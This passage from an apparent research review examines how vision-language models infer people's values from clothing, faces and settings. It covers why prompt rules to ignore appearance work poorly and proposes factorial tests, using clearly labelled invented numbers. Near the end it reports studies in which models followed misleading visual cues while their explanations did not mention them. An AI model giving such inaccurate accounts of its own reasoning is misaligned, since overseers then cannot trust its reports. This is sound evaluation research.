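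The text-only run was also small, with 918 responses, or three per model for each setting and kind of value, compared with thousands in the main experiment. Rankings based on so few lists will often be close to random, and random rankings give correlations near zero. Some of the apparent benefit of pictures may therefore come from having more data.

The same caution applies to the authority pattern. The average correlation for these four models was −0.54 with pictures and −0.18 without. Removing the pictures made the correlation positive for Molmo-7B and more negative for Qwen2.5-VL. Howard and colleagues infer that the association comes mainly from text and that pictures amplify it. Text is plausibly the main source, because three of the four models still showed the pattern without pictures, but the size of the amplification is uncertain.

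A picture can also change a model's moral judgements for reasons unrelated to culture. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models' own choices when moral foundations conflict. When the dilemmas were given in words, models weighed the foundations fairly evenly. When they were given as images, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, a larger version of one of the six models here, favoured care and loyalty more and largely stopped prioritising authority and purity. A difference between a model's responses to pictures and words is therefore not necessarily due to the country or religion shown.

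### Larger and newer models

Howard and colleagues ran InternVL3 with 1, 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters and found no clear trend in agreement with the surveys on religion, nationality or income as model size increased. From the smallest model to the largest, the authority correlations were −1.00, −0.67, −0.50 and −0.67.

Qwen3.6-27B, the larger and newer of the two Qwen models, matched the MFQ-2 across countries far better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did (0.73 against −0.07). But it also showed all three patterns, whereas the older model showed only the one about authority. Better knowledge of countries evidently does not prevent a model from treating one group of people differently. The study includes no large closed model, so it does not show how the strongest current systems would do.

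### Other people's opinions of a person

The surveys record what people say about themselves, while the models give an outsider's view. Even a well-informed neighbour might describe a person's values differently than that person would. Howard and colleagues reply that self-reports are still the best reference available, since asking people to judge strangers would add the judges' own prejudices.

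They also tested the objection by telling the models to imagine being the person in the picture. The authority pattern persisted in five of the six models, with Gemma-3 as the exception. All six still agreed less with the survey for Middle Eastern people across income settings, but the shortfall shrank from 0.47 to 0.10 for Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.45 to 0.34 for Gemma-3. So the patterns are not just a product of the third-person question, though for Qwen3.6-27B most of the second one was. (Role-play is not self-report either. The model is still guessing about a stranger, in the first person.)

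A more basic objection is that answers in perfect agreement with the surveys could still be wrong. The same woman appears in the church, the mosque and the temple, and a model must give her different values in each to match the surveys. This can be defended as reasoning from the available evidence, since most people in a mosque are Muslims and the model doesn't know that an editor put her there. But the setting is weak evidence of a person's values even in genuine photographs, because someone pictured in the Blue Mosque in Istanbul may be a tourist.

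### Refusing to answer

Gemma-4-31B mostly refused to attribute values to anyone. It declined 98 per cent of questions about national settings, 91 per cent about religious ones and over 99 per cent about income, typically replying that it could not determine a person's values from appearance or perceived context. It usually recognised the settings, picking the right religion for 85 per cent of the pictures and the right country for 75 per cent. The refusals are therefore probably due more to its training than to a lack of knowledge.

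Gemma-4-31B's refusals made stereotyped answers rare but did not remove the associations behind them. When it did answer, it relied on the same stereotypes as the other models. One answer for a person in Morocco listed hospitality, loyalty, honour, modesty, respect for elders and family solidarity.

The six main models refused far less often, and unevenly. InternVL3-8B refused 65 per cent of questions about political values but under 1 per cent of questions about moral or ethical values. It refused to judge the politics of a person in a church 72 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a mosque and 52 per cent for a Hindu temple. Refusing more often for some groups than for others protects people unequally. The refusals also affect the comparison with the surveys, because InternVL3-8B's political lists come from the minority of cases in which it answered.

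A model that refuses to state an association may still express it in another form. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested two image models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image and GPT-Image-1-mini, on sexual orientation, which is not a value but is equally impossible to read from a face. Both models consistently refused to say whether a pictured person was gay. Yet when asked to edit AI-generated faces to look gay or straight, Gemini refused only 5 of 8,016 requests and GPT refused 24 per cent. GPT sometimes refused a request and then carried it out when it was repeated. Image classifiers could tell the "gay" and "straight" versions apart with 83 to 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

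Datta and colleagues also asked for a description of the person in an edited picture as a character in a novel. A man edited to look Hispanic and gay became Javier, a passionate environmentalist and community organiser who teaches children about conservation. The description attributed values to him, although the researchers had not asked about his beliefs. Framing also had a large effect in the study by Howard and colleagues, where telling InternVL3-8B to imagine being the person cut its refusals in national settings from 27 to 2 per cent. They did not try that prompt on Gemma-4-31B.

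## Why telling a model to ignore appearance is unreliable

The easiest defence against a shortcut is an instruction in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues ask a model which of two drawings better fits a country's values, they add a "critical rule" that it must "ignore appearance and regional cues in the images" and choose based on value signals alone. They count ethnicity, clothing style, language, architecture, geography and scenery among these cues.

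They report no results without the rule, so its effect is unknown. Other researchers have tested similar instructions, but on different tasks, such as naming dishes and counting legs. The gains were mostly small or inconsistent.

### What the rule could change in *ValueGround*

The two drawings in a *ValueGround* pair come from the same base picture, and reviewers accepted a pair only if the drawings matched closely apart from the intended contrast. If both drawings show a couple with the same faces, clothes and kitchen, a model that disregards the instruction to ignore appearance can't use those features to choose between them. Removing the instruction might therefore change few answers, but that would be because the drawings match and would not show that models follow the instruction.

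Matching the drawings still leaves one way for appearance to affect the answers. Wang and colleagues use the same couple for all 13 countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and Japan. If the couple look East Asian, their looks can't directly favour drawing A over drawing B, but could affect which country the model answers for, so that a question about Nigeria gets an answer that partly fits Japan. This is plausible because Gemma-3 listed piety, modesty and honour for a Middle Eastern man in an American setting, even though the question was about the national context. The rule to ignore appearance might prevent such a mix-up or have no effect.

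Wang and colleagues also ask the same questions with the two answers written out instead of drawn. Average accuracy fell from 72.8 per cent with words to 65.8 per cent with drawings. But the worded prompt leaves out the instruction to ignore appearance, so both the format and the instructions differed. The drawings probably cause most of the fall, but a model that takes the instruction too literally could also lose accuracy by ignoring scenery it needs. For example, the World Values Survey asks whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth, and an artist could hardly draw the two answers without scenery such as a river, a forest or a factory.

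In one of the study's control tasks, models only have to match each drawing to the answer it illustrates. The prompt tells them not to use anything they associate with a country, but it also does not name the country, a safeguard that would work even if the models ignored the instruction.

Finding out what the rule does would take pictures in which appearance differs, shown with and without the rule. Suppose that swapping the couples' looks changes 30 answers in 100 without the rule and 24 with it, and that simply repeating the same pictures changes 10 either way. The effect of appearance above the noise floor would then be about 20 answers without the rule and 14 with it, so the rule would have removed roughly a third of the effect. (These figures are invented.)

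### "Not from surrounding cues"

Irawan and colleagues tested such an instruction on ConfusedTourist, in which a misleading flag or landmark appears next to a dish, garment or instrument. In their usual prompt, they asked for the object's name and country of origin. In the new one, they asked for its "traditional name and origin" and told the model to answer from "the object itself, not from surrounding cues".

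The paper's main text describes a measurable increase in accuracy, but its appendix calls the improvement inconsistent, and neither gives a figure. With the new prompt, the model found the object and answered correctly in some examples, but its answers were still confused in others. In one clothing example, the prompt turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, because the new prompt both added the instruction and removed words that the team suspected of directing attention to the flag. The evidence is also mostly selected examples with attention heatmaps, so it shows that the wording can matter, but not how often it helps.

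### "Only what is visible"

The best figures come from a counting study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. It also used flags, chess sets, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The five models tested answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 17 per cent of questions about the altered ones. About three quarters of their answers on the altered set were the ones that would normally be correct, such as four legs for a puma.

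The researchers then put an instruction before each question, telling the model not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to "answer only based on what is visible in the image". In a separate test, they asked the model to double-check its answer. They also tried removing or substantially changing the background, without any added instruction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

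| Model | Plain question | "Only what is visible" | Double-check | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 19.7 | 20.2 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 20.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 39.7 |
| o3 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 21.0 | 35.3 |
| o4-mini | 20.3 | 22.3 | 20.6 | 32.5 |
| Average | 17.1 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 38.1 |

The instruction raised average accuracy by 1.87 points. GPT-4.1 and o3 gained about half a point, no more than the variation between repeated runs that Vo and colleagues measured for two of the other models. Four of the five models gained more from the request to double-check, although it named no shortcut to avoid. Some of the benefit of an instruction may therefore come from making the model look again, whatever its content.

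Changing the picture helped about eleven times as much as the instruction did. Part of that gain may have come from making the legs or stripes easier to see. But the share of familiar answers also fell from 76 to 35 per cent, so the background must have been causing many of them.

A more specific warning had a much larger effect on one model. On the animal pictures, Vo and colleagues gave two models labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, told them the labels were verified, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10 to 61 per cent. o4-mini gave the usual number of legs far less often, in 13 per cent of answers instead of 97, but most of its new answers were still wrong, and its accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8 per cent.

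The same could happen with values. A model might stop assuming that a family holds conservative opinions because of Urdu calligraphy, but still overlook the father feeding the toddler. Designers of value tests also can't copy the hint, because it reveals that the usual answer is wrong. The equivalent would be telling the model that this family disagrees with most people in its country.

A model can safely ignore its prior knowledge when counting the puma's legs, because they are all in the picture. To answer a question about Brazil, it needs its prior knowledge of Brazilian opinion and must ignore only the associations that the couple's looks bring up. That distinction is harder to make, so failing at the easier one is a bad sign, though it isn't direct evidence about values. All five models also date from 2025. GPT-5 scored 31 per cent on the altered pictures with the plain question, well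 above the others, but the published comparison of instructions doesn't include it.

### A photograph that has nothing to do with the task

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models disregard a person's looks without being told to when the task doesn't concern that person. They attached a portrait from FairFace to each prompt as if it showed the user, with a note such as "I've attached my photo", and asked for a story about an imaginary person. Each model wrote a story for each of 500 portraits per group.

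Another language model then extracted the main character's occupation, personality and similar traits. The researchers left out the character's gender and other demographic details, because matching those to the user could be harmless personalisation. They scored how much the groups differed on the remaining traits, from 0 (no difference) to 100 (the largest possible difference).

All 20 models scored above zero. For gender, GPT-5 scored 14.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 27.3 and InternVL3.5-14B, the worst, 48.0. Men's photographs more often led to stories about mechanics, and women's to stories about nurses. Some of each score will be due to chance, because two sets of 500 stories would differ a little even if the model ignored the photographs. But chance alone would not favour the stereotypical jobs.

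These models had no reason to use the portrait, and no value signal competed with it. An instruction to ignore appearance therefore has to suppress something models do without being asked. Refusing to judge people is also a poor substitute for ignoring their looks. GPT-5 refused 83 per cent of a sample of questions from SBBench, an earlier benchmark of questions about people in pictures, but none of the prompts in the new test, where the photograph could still affect the answer.

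### Why an instruction may fail

In the standard design, the vision encoder processes a picture without using the prompt, so the vectors it produces already mix appearance with conduct before an instruction can have any effect. In most language models, each vector can also draw only on earlier ones in the sequence. Wang and colleagues put their rule before the drawings, so it can at least influence how the language model processes them. If a user uploads a photograph and then adds "ignore her clothes", the instruction can affect only what the model does after processing the photograph.

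Models can name a country from a street scene or a garment, which is strong evidence that appearance cues are present in them. But a model doesn't necessarily use all the information it contains. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using the internal vectors of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model. The classifier was right 95 per cent of the time with the vision encoder's output, and 89 per cent with vectors from the language model's last layer. The complete model was right only half the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

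We want a model to ignore details such as a sari or a skin tone, but an instruction in the prompt gives only loose control over which information the model uses. This is a reasonable reading of the counting results, though the classifier experiment involved one small model and one question.

The instruction also contradicts itself when the visual cue is the value signal, as a headscarf can be in a question about religion, because the model must both ignore it and use it. How often this happens is unknown. Test designers can leave out such pictures, but users will still upload them.

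Naming the cues might even make a model attend to them more. Irawan and colleagues found that geographic words in the prompt accounted for much of the attention to the image in their examples, and the list in *ValueGround* includes "geography" and "ethnicity". Vo and colleagues found that printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the altered picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on average, and naming it in the prompt also lowered accuracy. In the study by Howard and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL's lists of values depended much less on the religious setting when the question didn't mention the depicted context.

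None of these studies compares an instruction to ignore a named cue with the same instruction without the name, so they only make the idea plausible. Vo and colleagues also report that models answered wrongly even when they attended to the correct region, so attention is an imperfect guide to the answer. Researchers could easily test the idea directly with *ValueGround*'s rule by deleting the list of things to ignore, keeping the request to use value signals, and checking whether the answers change.

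The answer alone doesn't show whether the instruction failed, because the model could choose A either by considering the tension between a couple or by matching their faces to the country. Wang and colleagues also ask for a brief reason, but this helps only a little, since the reason may not mention the faces.

### Instructions that worked on text models

Anti-bias instructions have worked well in some text-only tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2 on hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, while varying the person's age, gender and race. Without special instructions, the model treated some groups differently. The differences shrank greatly when the researchers added that discrimination was illegal or that the model should disregard demographic information, and the decisions otherwise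 stayed much the same.

This shows that a model can follow such an instruction, at least when the prompt states a person's race in words. A prompt that describes a loan applicant as a 40-year-old Black woman states her race and her income in separate words. A photograph doesn't separate a woman's looks from what she is doing in this way, which may make the same instruction harder to follow. Nobody has shown that this explains the weaker results with pictures, since the studies also differ in their models and tasks.

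Even with text, anti-bias prompts also work in fewer settings than they first seemed to. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models which job applicants to interview. The prompts worked when the set-up was simple. When the researchers added realistic hiring details, such as a description of the company's culture or a request to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, the models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men despite the prompts, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

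So even if *ValueGround*'s rule works on pairs of tidy drawings, it might not work on a cluttered family photograph with a long question attached, and an evaluator would have to test it there too. The rule takes little effort to add and may help some models, so it is worth keeping as long as nobody relies on it to control for appearance.

### Changing the picture or the model instead

The most direct alternative is to remove the cue. In the counting study, removing backgrounds improved the five models' results by an average of 21 points, the largest average gain that Vo and colleagues obtained. For value questions, however, this may also remove relevant evidence, such as the toddler's high chair or the laptop bag that shows who is going out to work. It may also make a model rely more on the person's face, as GeoBiaset suggests.

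On some of the counting questions, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the reasoning got longer, then declined. When o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the picture, it did so for only 30 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy was 25 per cent. Training made more difference. Three models trained to count or to point at objects, including the very small Moondream-2B, averaged 36 per cent. The equivalent for values would be training on many pictures in which looks and conduct suggest different values, but the counting results don't show whether a model would apply what it learned to new kinds of clothing or scenery.

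Another approach is to show the model several counterfactual images and average its answers. With K versions of a picture that differ only in the cue, the averaged probability of an answer is

P(answer) = (1/K) Σ P(answer | version k)

where the sum runs over the K versions. Take the father feeding his toddler, and suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 that the parents think children suffer when a mother works. With the clothes and calligraphy changed to suggest three other countries, it gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35. The average is 0.45, so the answer changes from "agree" to "disagree". (These figures are invented too.) If every starting picture leads to the same four versions, the answer no longer depends on which one the user uploaded, and the model doesn't have to obey any instruction.

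Averaging a model's answers over K versions of a picture takes at least K times the computation, plus the editing of K − 1 pictures. The editor may also change more than the clothes, as portrait editors did when they lightened people's skin without being asked. Averaging makes the answer independent of the cue, but the answer can still be wrong, because a model that misreads the father's conduct in all four versions will still misread it on average. Averaging also doesn't help when clothing is the evidence, since averaging over women with and without headscarves discards the value signal.

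Karvonen and Marks instead found the directions in the model's internal vectors that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model ran. The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, even in the realistic settings where prompts had failed. This is the best evidence that changing a model's internal representations can work where instructions don't, though it comes from text-based hiring decisions.

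The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which users of closed models don't have. A value test would also need a more selective version. If the prompt is about Pakistan, the edit must remove only the influence of the shalwar kameez and keep the model's information about the country. Researchers could edit only the vectors that come from the picture, but those vectors also encode what the father is doing, and removing the information about his clothes might damage the rest.

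## Measuring how far an answer follows appearance

Karvonen and Marks could tell that their intervention worked because they measured the gap in interview rates between groups. A value test with pictures needs a similar measure, one that rises when a model relies on appearance but not when it merely knows little about a country. This requires a factorial design, in which the test varies conduct and appearance independently.

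### Crossing conduct with looks

Suppose the survey's reference answer for Pakistan is "agree" on the statement that children suffer when a mother works for pay. A designer edits one drawing of a family at breakfast into four versions. In two, the toddler clings to the departing mother in tears, which illustrates "agree". In the other two, the toddler eats happily while she leaves, which illustrates "disagree". One version of each scene shows people and clothes typical of Pakistan, and the other shows people and clothes typical of Sweden.

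In every trial, the model chooses which of two drawings, one "agree" and one "disagree", better fits the values of Pakistan. The four drawings make four such pairs.

| Looks in the "agree" drawing | Looks in the "disagree" drawing | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani | Pakistani | Matched |
| Swedish | Swedish | Matched |
| Pakistani | Swedish | Supporting |
| Swedish | Pakistani | Opposing |

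Appearance cannot favour either drawing in a matched pair. A model that only matches faces and clothes to the word "Pakistan" picks the right drawing in the supporting pair and the wrong one in the opposing pair.

The model should see every pair in both orders, in case it tends to pick the first drawing. Chen and colleagues discarded inconsistent answers, but here it is better to keep all answers and average over the two orders. If the model's answer changes with the order, its preference between the drawings is probably weak, and a face is most likely to change the answer in such cases.

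It also helps to ask about Sweden with the same four drawings. If the Pakistani-looking drawings are clearer or prettier, the model may prefer them for that reason. That preference would inflate the measured effect for Pakistan and shrink it for Sweden by about as much, so the average of the two figures is more reliable than either one.

### The cue effect

The *cue effect* is accuracy on supporting pairs minus accuracy on opposing pairs:

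C = A(supporting) − A(opposing)

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of supporting pairs correctly, 65 per cent of matched pairs and 45 per cent of opposing pairs. (These figures and all results below for this test are invented.) Its cue effect is 80 − 45 = 35 points. Compared with matched pairs, helpful appearances raise accuracy by 15 points and unhelpful ones lower it by 20.

The 35 points have a simple reading if the model goes by looks on a fixed share *s* of the questions and by conduct on the rest, where it is right with probability *a*. Then

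A(supporting) = s + (1 − s)a

A(opposing) = (1 − s)a

and the difference is *s*. Looks would decide 35 per cent of the questions, and on the others the model would be right 69 per cent of the time (0.45/0.65). This account also predicts the score on matched pairs. If the model guesses when looks give it nothing to go on, it should score 62.5 per cent, and if it falls back on conduct, 69 per cent. The invented 65 lies between them.

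In real models, appearance may instead push every answer slightly and change only those that were nearly undecided. A very accurate model would then show a small cue effect even if the push were as strong as in a less accurate model. Where a model's probabilities are available, an evaluator should report how far those probabilities move as well as how many answers change.

The cue effect can also be negative. A model that avoids the typical-looking drawing, perhaps because of an instruction about stereotypes, is still responding to appearance. An average near zero might combine a strong positive effect for one country with a negative effect for another, so results are worth reporting by country.

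Suppose the prompt now includes a rule to ignore appearance, like the one Wang and colleagues used, and accuracy falls to 78 per cent on supporting pairs and rises to 50 per cent on opposing pairs. The cue effect drops from 35 points to 28, a reduction of a fifth. Average accuracy on the two kinds of pair rises only from 62.5 to 64 per cent, which would look like a trivial gain and would not show where it came from.

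The cue effect does not need a noise floor subtracted from it, unlike the sensitivity score for lists of values. Random changes of answer are as likely to shift the result towards one look as the other, so they cancel out on average and only increase the sampling error.

### Sampling error with 220 questions

Wang and colleagues found 224 World Values Survey questions that they could illustrate well, so a realistic test would have about 220 questions. The invented model's results for one country might break down as follows.

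| | Right on opposing pair | Wrong on opposing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Right on supporting pair | 88 | 88 |
| Wrong on supporting pair | 11 | 33 |

The cue effect is (88 − 11)/220, or 35 per cent. Each question contributes +1, 0 or −1, so the standard error is

√[(0.40 + 0.05 − 0.35²)/220] ≈ 0.039

which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 27 to 43 points. With 220 questions and one country, an evaluator can be confident that this model goes by looks to a considerable extent.

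The effect of the rule is much harder to establish. If the results with and without the rule correlate at 0.5 across questions, the interval for the 7-point reduction runs from about −0.5 to 14.5, so the rule may have removed two fifths of the effect or none of it. Detecting a reduction of this size four times out of five would take roughly 520 questions, and Wang and colleagues started with only 290 candidates.

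Adding countries helps less than one might expect. With the 13 countries in *ValueGround*, 220 questions make 2,860 results, but if the artist has drawn an ambiguous toddler, the drawing can mislead the model about all 13 countries. Suppose results for the same question correlate at 0.3 between countries. The effective number of independent results is then

2,860 / (1 + 12 × 0.3) ≈ 620

Treating all 2,860 as independent would give a standard error less than half its true size. Second drawings and swapped orders reduce the noise in each question's result, but they don't add new questions.

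The remedy is a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole questions. A program draws 220 questions at random from the 220, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn question keeps all its answers, for every country, kind of pair and order. The program computes the cue effect for each of several thousand draws and takes the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of results. Chen and colleagues resampled source photographs instead, which kept all ten faces edited from one photograph together. When Llama-3.2-90B judged who was better educated, the favoured group's average win rate was 68 per cent, with an interval of 64 to 72.

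Even the questions are not fully independent, since several in a row cover related topics, such as trust in different kinds of people. Resampling whole blocks of related questions would give a more cautious interval. Either way, the interval applies only to the thirteen countries tested, which are too few to represent the rest of the world.

### The survey's answer and the model's own

The cue effect measures how often a model picks the typical-looking drawing when the two drawings differ in looks, regardless of which answer counts as right. With the invented scores of 80 and 45 per cent, the model picks the typical-looking drawing 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a model that ignores looks. Reversing the reference answer to every question would swap the supporting and opposing pairs, and would also swap right and wrong answers. The scores would become 55 and 20 per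 cent, but the difference would still be 35 points.

This is a considerable advantage, because survey labels are fallible. An outdated average, or one that lands on the wrong side of the midpoint as in invented country Y, distorts a model's accuracy but leaves its cue effect alone. (The argument assumes that the model answers both mixed pairs. If it refuses one of them more often, the symmetry breaks down.)

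The labels still matter for interpreting the errors, and the model's text-only answers are a useful second reference. Suppose that, of the 88 questions the invented model gets right only when looks help, it gave the survey's answer in words to 60 and the opposite answer to 28. In the 60 cases, the model had the relevant information about the country but still chose the wrong drawing when looks pointed to it, which fits override. In the other 28, it lacked the information, and looks led it to the right drawing by luck.

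Some of the 60 would have gone wrong anyway. Even with drawings matched in looks, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini changed its answer in 22 per cent of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 39 per cent, when the options for the same question and country were drawings instead of words. Such a change is a *cross-modal reversal*. An evaluator should compare the reversal rate on opposing pairs with the rate on matched pairs, and attribute only the excess to looks. The worded answer can also be wrong. If a model repeats a stereotype in words and then picks the drawing that fits it, its two answers agree but both are wrong.

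### Published studies supply the parts

No published study appears to have run this test on survey values, so the design above combines parts that researchers have used separately. Wang and colleagues vary the value signal and keep appearance constant. Yadav and colleagues vary the country shown, but their pictures show no behaviour relevant to the survey question.

*NormViz* comes closer in one respect, because it scores pictures in pairs. Each of its 3,272 pairs contrasts two behaviours, such as giving a Japanese host a plate decorated with four fish (an unlucky number) or with three. A model sees the pictures one at a time and scores only if it classifies both correctly. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, got 25.3 per cent of pairs right. A factorial test could likewise count a question only if the model is right on both the supporting and the opposing pair. The invented model would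 then score 40 per cent (88 of 220). But *NormViz* does not vary looks separately from behaviour. Nearly two thirds of its pictures come from a generator that drew the two scenes in a pair independently, so many pairs may also differ in more than the behaviour.

The subtraction has a close precedent outside the study of culture. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures how far a model relies on a cue by taking its error rate when the cue misleads and subtracting its error rate under a matched edit that does not mislead. In one version, the misleading edit pastes a sentence into the picture denying that an object is present, and the control pastes in a sentence confirming that it is. Both pictures contain pasted text, so the difference in error rates reflects the content of that text.

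Psychologists who study perception were using conflicting cues before these models existed. They let two cues to the same quantity disagree and infer the weight of each from the answer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies this method to an image and a written statement about the same quantity, and compares each cue's weight with the weight its reliability justifies. Depending on the model, the mean weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the justified weight ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. This comparison is easy in a value test, because appearance should get no weight when the prompt names the country.

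People may also give some weight to appearance cues. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) collected human answers to the same 20,160 pictures with conflicting cues that it showed to models. Collecting human answers to the breakfast drawings would show whether a large cue effect is peculiar to models. It might also show that the toddler's mood is hard to read, in which case anyone would rely on other clues.

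Generating two candidate pairs of drawings for each of 220 questions would cost around $100 per country, based on the average of about 22 cents per pair that Wang and colleagues spent. Human checking would cost far more. *NormViz* recruited 212 people from the 16 countries and kept only 39 per cent of its 8,456 candidate pairs.

### What the drawings may get wrong

An edit that changes a family's looks may change other things as well. Chen and colleagues concede that even their face-only edits could alter a person's apparent age or expression, or details such as hair and collar. Expression matters a great deal when the question is about a distressed child. One control is a placebo edit, which replaces the Pakistani family with another Pakistani family. Any preference between the original and the replacement would then come from the editing or from chance differences between the two families.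 In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, placebo edits changed two models' answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object in question did. The ratio may not be as low for faces.

The looks also have to suggest the country, and ethnicity often does not. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* argues that physical appearance alone does not reliably indicate culture. It is hard to say what a typical Brazilian looks like, and nobody could draw a Kenyan face that could not also be Nigerian. If a model cannot tell which of two drawings is meant to look Brazilian, a cue effect of zero shows only that the cue was weak. Evaluators should therefore ask the model in a separate conversation which country each drawing suggests, and report its answer alongside the cue effect.

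Adding clothes and buildings makes the country easier to recognise, but the test then cannot show which cue the model used. Varying four cues independently would take 16 versions of each scene instead of two. Changing all four together first, and separating them only for countries where the combined effect is large, would require fewer versions.

The most awkward problem is that image generators add details they associate with a country, including how people behave. In an example from *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Nano Banana 2 drew a guest and a higher-status host talking face to face, both when the prompt named no country and when it named the United States. When the prompt named China, the host became an older man in a Zhongshan suit, and the guest bowed slightly and offered an object with both hands, although the prompt had not asked for deference. In all three commercial systems tested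 with India and Thailand, naming either country also produced scenes with more hierarchy and less individualism than naming the United States did.

This would contaminate a question about respect for authority, because the "typical" drawing would contain more of the value signal. As a partial check, the designer can show all four drawings to the model and to some people from the country, without naming a country, and ask them to match each drawing to an answer. If they recognise "disagree" less often in the Pakistani-looking version than in the Swedish-looking one, the edit has changed the value signal, and the designer must redraw the picture. The clothes may still be a caricature, and a model could respond more strongly to a caricature than to the way people in Lahore actually dress.

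Generated pictures may exaggerate effects for other reasons too. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of models that act as judges, generated pairs of pictures meant to differ only in a cultural cue. When it tested 30 pairs of real photographs, the models' bias was in the same direction but smaller.

### What explanations reveal about cues

Reading a model's explanations takes much less work than drawing four pictures per question. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested how well explanations reveal the use of a cue. Their tasks involved the colours of polygons, recoloured photographs, and judgements of art style and visual similarity. They added marks on the picture, a written hint, or both, pointing to a particular answer, but left the evidence needed to answer correctly in place. The main tests used four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, InternVL3.5-8B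 and Gemma-3-4B. A language model recorded which cues each explanation mentioned, and its labels matched the human reviewers' final labels in 112 of 113 judgements.

The clearest results come from 50 polygon pictures that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly when there was no hint.

| | Misleading marks | Misleading marks and text |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested wrong answer | 44 | 49 |
| Did so without mentioning any cue | 40 | 6 |

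When the researchers added text, the model's explanations mentioned the cues far more often, but the model also made more errors. Of the 49 errors with both cues, 35 explanations mentioned only the text, three only the marks, five both and six neither. Only eight mentioned the marks, although marks alone had misled the model on 44 of the same 50 pictures.

The 41 explanations that omitted the marks do not prove that the marks affected those answers, since the text alone might have caused the errors. The researchers also did not check whether the model had noticed the marks. The condition without text is better evidence that the marks can affect an answer even when the explanation omits them. Only the marks had changed in that condition, and 40 of the 44 errors came with an explanation that never mentioned them.

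Newer models differed widely in smaller tests with both cues. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and similarity, and none of those answers acknowledged it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon pictures and acknowledged it in all 20 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on 15 of 36 polygon pictures and mentioned them in 13 of those answers.

Asking models to acknowledge cues made them do so more often but did not reliably make them harder to mislead. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL 40 polygon pictures and told it to describe its evidence first and acknowledge any cues. The number of errors in which it mentioned no cue fell from six to zero, but the total stayed at 39. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the same request increased errors in seven and reduced them in three.

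A further experiment casts doubt on whether the reasoning in an explanation produces the answer. On 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, Qwen2.5-VL got three right when it continued from its own misled reasoning. When the researchers substituted the reasoning it had given without cues, it got 30 right. When they supplied only its earlier answer, with no reasoning, it got 38 right, and when they supplied the reasoning with the answer removed, it got one. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by containing the answer. (The stripped reasoning was mostly generic, so a more specific explanation might have done better.)

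These rates can't be carried over to values, because a mark endorsing answer C is unusual on a polygon, while a shalwar kameez is ordinary in a family picture. In a factorial test, though, an evaluator could measure the equivalent directly by taking the 88 questions where appearance changed the answer and counting how many explanations mention faces or clothes.

### Replacing internal activations

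When a model's weights are public, researchers can also intervene on its activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. They run the model on two inputs that differ in one cue, then repeat the second run with one layer's activations copied from the first. If the answer changes, something in the copied activations can affect it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a blended version of this method in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* to study gender bias in eight open models. They kept the photograph the same and changed a word in the prompt, asking whether the photograph contained, say, a male nurse and then a female nurse. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blending in activations at the last layer of the language model accounted for 65 per cent of the effect of changing the word, compared with 33 per cent at the first layer.

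Replacing activations in LLaVA's vision encoder accounted for about 34 per cent of the effect, which is puzzling because that encoder does not receive the prompt. Its activations should be identical whichever word the prompt contains, so replacing them should change nothing. In InstructBLIP, the corresponding figures were close to zero, as expected. Until someone explains the difference, the figures for LLaVA's vision layers are poor evidence about where bias arises.

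Zhao and colleagues caution that forcing activations into a layer shows what the model would do under that intervention. Their estimates of how much the same route contributes in normal operation were near zero. They also weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one at a time, to test whether weakening the most sensitive layers reduced bias most. The correlation between sensitivity and bias reduction was only 0.33, which means very little with six layers, and weakening the second most sensitive layer barely changed the bias score. Even the larger changes in the score may have come from damage to the model's ability to process images.

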